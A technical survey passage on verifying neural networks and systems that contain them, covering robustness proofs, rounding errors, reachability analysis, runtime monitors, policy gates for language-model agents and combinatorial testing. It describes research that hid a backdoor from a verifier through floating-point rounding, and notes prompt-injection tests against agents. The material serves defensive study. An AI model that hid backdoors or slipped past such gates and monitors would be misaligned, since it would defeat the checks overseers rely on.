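Most of the image queries concern local robustness. For a chosen image *x*₀ and a distance ε, the network must give every image within ε of *x*₀ the same label as *x*₀. The distance between two images is usually the largest difference in any single pixel value. This avoids having to define what a pedestrian looks like, because the label of *x*₀ is used as the correct label for its neighbours. If that label is wrong, the proof shows that the network is wrong throughout the region.

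If each pixel in the robot's camera frame can change by up to two grey levels, it has five possible values, so one proof covers about 5⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 10²⁸⁶³, frames, more than any amount of testing could cover. But the camera has 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible frames, so the proof covers only about one in 10⁷⁰⁰¹ of them. It probably doesn't cover the frame in which the same person has moved slightly to one side, because the pixels along the person's outline would change by far more than two levels.

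The MetaRoom benchmark shows how small these regions can be when the changes have a physical meaning. Each query tests whether an image classifier for indoor robots keeps its answer when the camera moves. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 queries, but Ladner and colleagues give typical camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The proofs may well be correct, but a robot's camera moves further than that whenever the robot drives.

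Some verifiers get around the problem by attaching an image generator to the network. In one set of queries, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier recognises all of them. The generator's few inputs describe changes that matter to people, such as the degree of slant. The proof covers every image the generator can produce for the chosen inputs, but nobody has proved that these include every image a camera could take.

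Useful properties are easier to state when the inputs are physical quantities. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The properties require, for example, that the estimate stays within an expected range when the sensor readings do, or that it moves in the expected direction when they change. Seven tools solved all 62 of these queries in 2026. Bollig mentions that people can also define fairness exactly, for example by requiring that a network that assesses loan applications ignores sensitive features.

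No physical quantity or formula defines "contains a pedestrian". An engineer can prove robustness around a million photographs of pedestrians and still have no proof about the next pedestrian. The million proofs are evidence that the network is stable, but extending that conclusion to photographs nobody has taken would require a statistical argument.

### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. A ReLU has one bend, so two cases describe it completely. In a transformer's attention layers, the network multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and then applies the softmax function, which turns a list of scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ into shares that add up to one:

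*y*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₙ)).

Each share depends on every score, and the function is curved everywhere, so fixing a few on/off choices never makes it linear. Verifiers can still enclose it between straight lines over a small range, but the bounds are looser and splitting is not guaranteed to finish.

The vision transformers in the competition are small even for research models. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalisation. They classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best tool in 2025 proved 125 of the 200 robustness properties, for changes of at most 1 step out of 255 in each colour value. A thorough search had already found no counterexamples to any of the 200, so many of the 75 undecided properties may also be true.

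Other work proves how accurate a very small transformer is across all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with a single attention layer to output the largest of a few numbers. This task has an exact definition, so a proof can compare the output with the correct answer. If there are four numbers with 64 possible values each, a brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works, for instance that its attention layer gives the most weight to the largest number.

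"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on 151 small trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the guarantees weakened less when the proof relied on a more faithful explanation of how the model works. The main obstacle was the many small deviations from that explanation, which had no recognisable pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each deviation, and the worst cases add up. Larger models presumably contain many more such deviations, and most of their tasks have no exact definition of a correct answer.

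Most proofs about language-processing networks do not cover the transformer. The sentence classifiers in the competition recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A transformer, which is not verified, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with only about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. To create a query, researchers generate variations of a sentence, convert them into lists and draw a box around the results. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer for every point in the box. A rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

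The largest transformer in the competition's vision set has 76,000 parameters, about a million times fewer than a language model with 70 billion. Research on verifying larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by the developers of the tool NeuralSAT. Its subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Even if such methods can compute bounds for a large language model, somebody still has to decide which texts belong in *X* and which answers in *Y*.

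### Wrong answers and rounding

A verifier can be wrong when it reports that a property holds. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN and CORA each gave one incorrect answer, nnenum gave 58, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, a newcomer, gave 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of wrong proofs.

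The organisers may miss some wrong proofs because they usually do not know the right answer. They discover that a proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. To test for wrong proofs directly, the α,β-CROWN team designed queries with hidden counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. The 2025 set had 50 queries. CORA claimed to have proved 18 of the false properties and NeuralSAT 12, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN result deserves less weight because the tool's own developers designed the test.

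Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice because rounding errors meant that some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. The first scoring accepted only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, while the second also accepted those that missed by up to a millionth. All 30 false proofs counted as correct under the first scoring and wrong under the second. On the CIFAR-100 queries, the tool NNV came first under the first scoring, with 190 claimed proofs, but last under the second, which counted 19 of its answers as incorrect.

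The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within *X*. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. So two contradictory answers can still both earn points in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because any reference computation also involves rounding.

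Rounding can cause far larger errors than these. A common 32-bit number format has about seven significant digits, and above 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers. Consider the network

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

For *x* between 0.95 and 1, ordinary arithmetic gives *y* = *x*, so a verifier that reasons about real numbers can correctly prove that *y* ≥ 0.9. But a computer that uses the 32-bit format rounds the sum back to 16,777,216 and outputs 0. The program therefore violates the property for every input in the range, even though the proof is valid for the mathematical function.

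Researchers have exploited such errors deliberately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs to trained image classifiers that violated the robustness claims of a verifier that was complete in theory. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that changes the network's answers. The verifier missed the backdoor completely because of rounding errors. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

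Honest training is unlikely to produce weights arranged like this, but an untrusted supplier could arrange them deliberately. Anyone evaluating a network from such a supplier should therefore ask which arithmetic the verifier assumed.

### Proofs that another program can check

One response is to make the verifier produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed such a method in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The certificate lists the splits the verifier made and, for each resulting subproblem, a way to combine the constraints into a contradiction.

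In the first example above, the proof for the part with *x* ≥ 0 needs three facts. A counterexample to *y* ≤ 1.5 would have *y* > 1.5, the network gives *y* = *x* in this part, and the input range gives *x* ≤ 1. Adding them gives 1 > 1.5, which is false. In a larger network, the certificate also gives a multiplier for each constraint. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the splits cover every case. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, where it produced proofs in almost all cases and added little to the running time.

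A certificate needs an entry for every part that the verifier had to examine, so a query that takes millions of splits produces a very long proof. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, so nobody has independently checked most of the 1,982 proofs that the winning tool claimed in the 2026 main track. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal.

Certificates catch bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not rounding errors in the network. A valid certificate for the network with the constant 16,777,216 would still prove that *y* ≥ 0.9, because the bound holds for the real-number function. To cover the program that runs, the verifier has to include rounding in its bounds. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in 2026, does this for calculations on ordinary processors.

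An engineer can also prove a property with a margin larger than the rounding error. If the robot's score for "person" exceeds its score for "no person" by at least 0.01 throughout the region, and rounding can change the difference by no more than 0.001, the real machine will give the same answer. This argument requires a proven limit on the rounding error, and that limit depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

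## Verifying a system that contains a neural network

A proof about a network on its own covers individual inputs and their outputs. In a running system, an output turns a wheel or opens a valve, which changes the network's next input. The system can therefore fail even if the network satisfies the proved property at every step.

Take a system whose state is one number, *x*. At each step, a network reads *x* and outputs *u*, and the next state is *x*′ = *x* + *u*. Suppose a verifier has proved that *u* always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the network outputs 0.1 every time, a state that starts at 0 passes 1 on the eleventh step and keeps growing.

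Whether the system settles also depends on timing. If the network outputs exactly −*x*, the state reaches 0 in one step. If each measurement arrives one step late, a state that starts at 1 cycles forever through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The network is identical in both cases, so no proof about the network alone can establish whether the system settles.

The warehouse robot has the same problem. An engineer may have proved its network robust around a thousand photographs, but the robot's movements determine which frames the camera takes next, and those frames may lie outside every region the proofs cover.

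### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can enter over a period of time. Engineers call the physical process under control the plant, and the plant and the network together form a closed loop. Computing the exact set of next states is generally intractable, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain them. They proceed as follows:

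1. Start with a set that contains all allowed starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set, using bound propagation.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can enter under those outputs before the network acts again.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If it does not, take the states possible at the end of the period as the new starting set and repeat.

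If no overlap occurs before the time limit, the system is safe for that long. An overlap may be a real failure, or it may occur only because the computed sets are too large. Tools therefore also simulate individual runs to look for real violations.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network in the example keeps *u* within 0.1 of −0.5*x*, and *x* starts between −1 and 1. Then *u* lies between −0.6 and 0.6. A tool that treats *x* and *u* as independent adds the two ranges and gets [−1.6, 1.6] for *x*′. In the next step, *u* lies in [−0.9, 0.9] and the range of states grows to [−2.5, 2.5]. After ten steps, the range is about [−69, 69], which is too wide to prove anything useful.

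The value 1.6 would require *x* = 1 and *u* = 0.6, but the network can output 0.6 only when *x* = −1. A better tool keeps track of the relation between *x* and *u* by writing *u* = −0.5*x* + *e*, where *e* is an error between −0.1 and 0.1. Substituting gives *x*′ = 0.5*x* + *e*, which lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. This range is inside the starting range, so |*x*| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant and the proof holds for all time. At later steps the range shrinks to ±0.4, ±0.3 and ±0.25, and approaches ±0.2.

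*Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes concrete reachability, which passes only ranges from step to step, from symbolic reachability, which expresses each state in terms of the starting state and all the errors since. The symbolic version also preserves relations between state variables. Suppose a state has two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and every step rotates it by 45 degrees around the centre. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is about 1.41 times as wide, and a tool that keeps only ranges must rotate that whole box in the next step. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools combining a network verifier with a separate plant analyser often had large errors of this general kind.

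Another remedy is to split the starting set. If a tool divides [−1, 1] into three equal pieces, it can treat *x* and *u* as independent within each piece and still calculate that no state exceeds 0.94 after one step. But with 12 state variables, dividing every range into three gives 3¹² = 531,441 pieces. To reduce the computation required, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which computes the states that lead into a given set.

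Engineers can also prove a property for all time without computing a series of sets. In the example, |*x*′| is at most 0.5|*x*| + 0.1, which is less than |*x*| whenever |*x*| exceeds 0.2. The distance from zero therefore keeps falling towards 0.2. A function that proves a property in this way, as |*x*| does here, is called a certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents certificates as an alternative to finite abstractions of physical systems, which are prone to state space explosion. Abate trains a neural network on sample runs to act as the certificate, then uses an SMT solver to check that it meets the required conditions in every state. As with invariants from language models, a sound solver rejects bad candidates.

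### What tools verified in ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" that does not rank its entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) presents the results for systems with neural network controllers. Four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks have up to 12 state variables each, and their networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

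The 12 benchmarks contain 23 queries. Together, the tools proved 14, found violations in seven and left two unresolved. The table shows a selection.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | Two tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Two tools proved it |
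| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Open |

The number of state variables does not predict difficulty well, since both open problems have only four. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second, and each step can add to the overestimate in the computed sets. CORA proved the cart's property only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width, leaving 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

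The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the docking target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear rule. The margin is also small. At the closest starting point, the limit is about 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so a slight overestimate in the computed set is enough to break the rule. JuliaReach succeeded once it halved the range of starting velocities.

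Results for the quadrotor depended heavily on the choice of method. CORA proved its property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only after six of the starting ranges were cut to a hundredth of their width, which reduced the starting set to one part in 10¹² of its original volume.

Some results depended on how the tools modeled the system around the network. Three tools proved that a single pendulum enters its safe range in time, while immrax found a run in which it does not. The other tools model a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between, whereas immrax models one that acts continuously. Both results may be correct because they concern different systems.

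Another benchmark uses nine networks that advise a pilot on how to avoid a second aircraft. For one starting rate of descent, the aircraft keep a safe distance if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration. A proof about the networks' advice would not reveal this difference.

Training can make the loop easier to verify. For the robot that avoids an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds with a standard controller and 2.3 seconds with one whose training accounted for uncertainty about the state.

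The tools solved essentially the same queries as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster. Sasaki and colleagues still see state space explosion and scale as problems in both the networks and the plants, and suggest that the repeated interaction between them may be a cause. All of these networks receive measurements such as speed and position, whereas the warehouse robot's network receives 4,096 pixels. Analyzing that network in a loop with the robot would require a model of which image the camera produces in each state of the warehouse.

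### Proving the parts under assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids analysing the whole loop at once. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system with a camera into two halves. One contains the controller and the physical dynamics, and the other contains the sensor and the network that interprets its images. Let *P* be the safety property of the whole system and *A* an assumption about what the perception half reports. The proof needs two results:

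- The controller and dynamics satisfy *P* whenever the reports they receive satisfy *A*.
- The sensor and perception network always satisfy *A*.

Together they imply that the whole system satisfies *P*. The engineer can prove each with a different tool, and neither tool has to explore every combination of the two halves' states.

For the warehouse robot, *P* is that it never exceeds walking speed when a person is less than two metres away. Suppose its top speed is 3 metres per second, walking speed is 1.4, and it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A person walks towards it, and 0.2 seconds pass before it starts to brake. The gap closes by 0.88 metres during the delay. Braking to walking speed takes another 0.8 seconds, in which the robot covers 1.76 metres and the person 1.12. Since two metres must still separate them, the robot must start responding when the person is at least 5.76 metres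 away. The assumption *A* is therefore that the network reports every person within 5.8 metres, in every frame.

An engineer can prove the first result with ordinary methods, because *A* refers only to distances and reports. The second requires a proof that the network reports a person in every image that shows one within 5.8 metres, and nobody can define that set of images. The system as a whole therefore remains unproven, however thorough the work on the controller was.

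Changing *A* can make it easier to check but may break the other half of the proof. For example, a verifier could prove local robustness, but this doesn't imply that the network reports the next person in the aisle. Engineers could measure how often the network misses people in test images, but if it misses one in 10,000, the assumption that it never misses anybody is false, and the rule no longer supports any conclusion about *P*. They could weaken *A* to allow up to two missed frames in a row and make the system brake earlier to compensate, but they would still have to show that three misses in a row never occur.

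*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identified the main challenge as finding suitable assumptions and guarantees. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues still call for new languages to specify what it means for a perception component to be correct. They suggest probabilistic guarantees that hold for data similar to the training data. They also ask how to combine results from different techniques into one argument, and how to be sure the techniques all verified the same property.

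### A drug-delivery system

Assume-guarantee reasoning works much better when a network's inputs and outputs are quantities with a clear meaning. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to verify a network that sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network takes the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 ReLU units.

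The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit *L*, however long treatment lasts. In the model of the body, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls. If the body absorbs the drug at rate *a* and eliminates it at rate *b*, and the drug spreads through a volume *V*, a dose *D* has a peak of *KD*, where

*K* = (*a*/*b*)^(−*b*/(*a* − *b*)) / *V*.

If *c* is the current concentration and *f*(*c*) is the dose the network chooses, the network must satisfy

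*c* + *K* *f*(*c*) ≤ *L*.

For example, rates of 1 and 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres give *K* ≈ 0.0155 per litre. If the limit is 40 milligrams per litre, a patient at 30 could then receive at most about 646 milligrams.

Since *K* and *L* are fixed numbers for each patient, the inequality is linear, and the network verifier Marabou can check it. A proof in the proof assistant Rocq, by induction on the number of doses, then shows that the inequality is enough to keep the system safe. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due. Earlier doses have passed their peaks by then, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most *K* *f*(*c*), which keeps the total within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. The result covers any number of doses, whereas step-by-step reachability analysis would have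 covered only a limited period, with errors that could grow at each step.

Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, because the software that connects them does not supply a certificate. A bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore invalidate the proof. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so they proved a slightly stronger property, which requires that almost no drug be given when the concentration is within 1 per cent of the limit. They used a simplified model of the body and trained the network on synthetic data. They also note that, for some systems, no linear property of the network is enough to guarantee safety.

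They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a network that always prescribed almost nothing would also pass the safety check. In the model, patients swallow the drug, but doctors usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem as stated also has a gap. It adds up only the doses the controller has given, so any drug already in the blood at the start limits the first dose but is missing from later totals. The inductive argument could probably cover this initial amount too if the controller always measured the full concentration.

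### Runtime monitors and Simplex

Engineers who cannot prove enough about a network can limit what it can do. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the system and a decision module switches to a simpler fallback controller when the high-performance controller's actions may be unsafe. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the decision module, but not the high-performance controller.

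The earlier system *x*′ = *x* + *u*, where *x* must stay between −1 and 1, can be kept safe even if nobody has proved anything about the network. Before each step, a monitor computes *x* + *u*. If the result is between −1 and 1, the monitor lets the network's output *u* through. Otherwise, it replaces *u* with −0.5*x*, which halves the state. The next state is between −1 and 1 in either case, so the system is safe with any network of any size. A person can check both cases of this proof by hand.

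This works only if the monitor can detect the danger. In the example, it has the exact value of *x* and can predict the next state. The robot's camera network may miss a person, so its monitor needs another source of information, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object. The scanner does not need to recognise people if the robot slows down for everything. This replaces a property that nobody can define with one about distances, but the robot will also slow down for boxes and shelves. Adding another camera and network may not help, because learned components often share faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. The paper, which extends Simplex from control to perception, recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor.

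A safe fallback must also exist. A warehouse robot can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for underground mines that has to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal, so its fallback is itself autonomous navigation that needs verification. The fallback only has to keep the system safe and, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises, need not match the main controller's performance.

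Finally, there must be enough time to reach safety. At 3 metres per second, the robot must start responding when a person is 5.76 metres away. If the scanner has a range of only four metres, even a perfect monitor would react too late. The same calculation gives a top speed of 2.2 metres per second for a four-metre range, so the engineer could limit the robot to that speed or buy a scanner with a longer range. In more complicated systems, the monitor can run a fast reachability analysis during operation to check whether the fallback would still work.

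There is no general rule for when to switch, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design one for each application. Some monitors use indirect signs of danger, such as an input that differs from the training data. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests several such signs. It also tells testers to verify that the monitor detects in real time when the model is unreliable, that the system switches in time in both directions, and that the fallback performs adequately. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue and response time. The guidebook warns that adding these parts can make testing considerably harder, because they can fail in combination.

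A monitor that guarantees safety does not guarantee that the system does its job. For example, a warehouse robot that brakes for every shelf would be safe but might never deliver anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most runtime filters for vehicles focus on hazards such as collisions. Its framework instead checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission.

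### Software built around a language model

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for instance to send an email or change a booking. Operators often write the rules for these actions into the model's instructions, but a tool may execute any correctly formatted request. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that when an agent breaks the rules by cancelling a non-refundable booking, the cancellation succeeds and no error appears.

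A gate between the agent and its tools can enforce such rules the way a Simplex monitor restricts a controller. The gate checks each proposed action before the call is made and blocks any that breaks a rule. As with the token-checking runtime that ARIA suggests, the proof holds whatever the model proposes.

The gate also needs reliable information. If a rule requires the customer's confirmation before a deletion, the agent's claim that the customer agreed is not enough. *NOMOS* (2026) presents gates that use only real tool results and messages from the user. They decide within microseconds, without calling a language model.

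Some rules depend on where information came from. Sending an email may be acceptable in general but not if its content comes from a confidential file. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes a system that records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each proposed action, so that rules can refer to that history.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem, checked in Lean, about a small programming language for agents. The language labels data and restricts where labelled data can flow. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. It is probabilistic because language models are, and it ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. The paper also tested an agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. The agent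 resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It was about as useful as CaMeL, a 2025 design, with CaMeL's security checks turned off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness.

A blocked agent also needs something safe to do next. Refusing a call is a simple fallback, but it may leave a task half finished. *Soteria* (2026) has the agent follow a plan verified beforehand, so the agent can return to it after the monitor blocks a call. Its rules include limits on sequences of tool calls and conditions that must hold before and after each call.

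People still have to get the rules right. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to propose rules and a solver to search them for gaps and conflicts before an administrator reviews the rules. The solver can do this because *ActGov* describes each action with a finite set of fields, which makes the state space finite. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) translates written policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. One model call generates the rules, another criticises them, and formal checks follow.

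A solver can prove that rules do not contradict each other or violate a stated requirement, but it cannot prove that they match the intended meaning of a policy document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that existing systems typically have a language model translate the document into rules and do not validate the result. The gate then reliably enforces the rules it receives, even if they are wrong.

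When an action's safety depends on its meaning, additional models can review it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies this idea to agents' proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. Its gate can guarantee that a change goes through only after the required approvals, but confidence that the change is good remains probabilistic.

The same limit applies to the text that an agent writes. Software can check that a reply has the right format, or that a refund it mentions matches the amount in the booking system. A proof checker can verify an answer that is a formal proof. But most replies are ordinary prose, and their truth depends on facts that no rule describes. A gate that stops an airline's agent from refunding a non-refundable ticket usually cannot stop the agent from telling the customer that the refund is on its way.

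## Choosing tests that cover interactions

Proofs and monitors leave some questions open, such as whether the robot's network reports every person in the aisle. Engineers have to rely on testing for these, but they can try only a tiny share of the conditions the robot will meet, so which conditions they combine can matter more than how many tests they run.

Engineers often test one part of a system at a time and leave everything else at its usual settings. This misses interaction faults, which appear only when two or more conditions hold together. For example, the warehouse robot must start responding when a person is 5.76 metres away. Suppose its network detects people at 7 metres in bright light and at 6 metres in dim light, both of which are far enough. Suppose also that a heavy load reduces its braking from 2 to 1.6 metres per second squared, so that it must start responding at 6.48 metres.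 The robot passes a test with a heavy load in bright light and a test with its usual load in dim light, but with a heavy load in dim light it responds about half a metre too late.

### What testing in sections leaves out

Suppose ten factors affect the robot, and each can take four values. Five, such as lighting and clothing, affect the camera image. The other five, such as load and floor surface, affect how the robot moves. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values.

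One team tests all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of the camera factors, with the movement factors at their defaults. Another team does the reverse. Both run the test with every factor at its default, so together they run 2,047 distinct tests.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which gives 720 value pairs. The teams cover every value pair within their own blocks. But 25 of the 45 factor pairs combine a camera factor with a movement factor, and for those pairs no test sets both factors to non-default values. Each factor has three non-default values, so the tests miss 3 × 3 = 9 value pairs for each of the 25 factor pairs, or 225 in total.

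The gap is larger for triples. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and 64 value combinations for each choice, or 7,680 triples in all. In 100 of the 120 choices, two factors come from one block and one from the other. For these choices, the tests cover a combination only if the single factor is at its default (16 combinations) or the other two both are (4 combinations). One combination meets both conditions, so the tests cover 19 of the 64 and miss 45. Across the 100 choices, they miss 4,500 triples.

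A test set's *t*-way coverage is the share of all value combinations of any *t* factors that appear in its tests. These 2,047 tests have a 2-way coverage of 69 per cent and a 3-way coverage of 41 per cent. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines a stricter measure, which counts a pair of factors only if every combination of their values appears in the tests. By that measure, the same tests cover 20 of the 45 pairs, or 44 per cent. Readers therefore need to know which measure a coverage figure uses.

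### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that contains every combination of values for any *t* factors at least once. It can be small because each test covers many combinations. A test of ten factors contains 45 value pairs and 120 value triples.

Any two four-valued factors have 16 value pairs, and each test covers only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests. By the same argument, covering all triples takes at least 4³ = 64 tests.

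Ten factors with four values each need more than 16 tests to cover all pairs of values. Any two factors have 16 value pairs, so 16 tests would have to include each pair exactly once, and no two tests could agree on more than one factor. Each value would occur in four tests, so the first test would share its value of each factor with three other tests, and with a different three for each factor. Ten factors would require 30 other tests, but there are only 15, which is enough for at most five factors.

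The table compares these lower bounds with arrays that Kuhn and colleagues generated for ten factors with four values each, using ACTS, a free NIST tool. It also shows how random tests perform.

| Combinations to cover | Number | Lower bound | Tests from ACTS | Share covered by as many random tests | Random tests needed to cover all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 720 | 16 | 30 | 86% | 145 |
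| Triples | 7,680 | 64 | 151 | 90% | 914 |
| Sets of four | 53,760 | 256 | 657 | 93% | 2,256 |

So 30 well-chosen tests cover every pair, whereas 2,047 tests in two sections miss 225 of them.

A common way to build an array is to add one factor at a time. Take four on/off factors *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, with 0 for off and 1 for on. The method starts with the four combinations of *A* and *B*. It then gives *C* a value in each test, choosing the one that covers the most new pairs. The values 0, 1, 1, 0 cover every pair that involves *C*. It does the same for *D*, but no choice of values in four tests covers every pair that involves *D*. If *D* also gets the values 0, 1, 1, 0, *C* and *D* are always equal, so the method adds two tests in which they differ.

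| Test | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | either | either | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | either | either | 1 | 0 |

These six tests replace 16 combinations, but five would have been enough. One would have every factor off, and the other four would each have exactly one factor off. Finding the smallest array is hard in general, so tools generate a reasonably small one instead.

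The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any *t* of *n* factors, with *v* values each, grows roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests. To cover all pairs of four-valued factors, ACTS needs 30 tests for ten factors and 37 for 20. Increasing *t* by one, however, multiplies the number of tests by about *v*.

Some combinations cannot occur, such as a robot that is charging while it drives. An array that includes them wastes tests and loses the other combinations those tests would have covered. Tools such as ACTS let the engineer exclude impossible combinations beforehand.

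### Random tests

Random tests need no algorithm, and they cover small combinations well. A random test contains a particular pair of values with probability 1/16, so the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is negligible. The chance that they all miss a particular triple is about one in seven million.

Any five factors with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 value combinations, so the chance that 1,000 random tests miss a particular one is (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.38. An array for triples would probably do worse, because its 151 tests contain at most 151 of these combinations and so miss at least 85 per cent of them.

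A very compact array can cover fewer large combinations than random tests. In one example from Kuhn and colleagues, an array for pairs contained 43 per cent of four-way combinations, while the same number of random tests contained 50 per cent. The array also detected slightly fewer failures. However, random tests are less likely to catch every fault when a program has many. If they cover 99 per cent of four-way combinations and the program has 20 independent four-way faults, the chance of catching all of them is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent.

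For large problems, Kuhn and colleagues suggest combining the methods by generating random tests, measuring their coverage and adding tests for the combinations still missing.

Neither method determines what the system should do in each test, and test inputs are of little use without a way to recognise a wrong result. The robot's speed rule provides one, because a test can measure speed and distance and report any violation.

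### How many conditions real failures needed

Covering pairs is enough only if no fault needs more than two conditions to trigger it. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure.

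They compared the results with earlier NIST studies of medical device recalls and of bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide adds network security software and a module of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by at most the stated number of conditions.

| System | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
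|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
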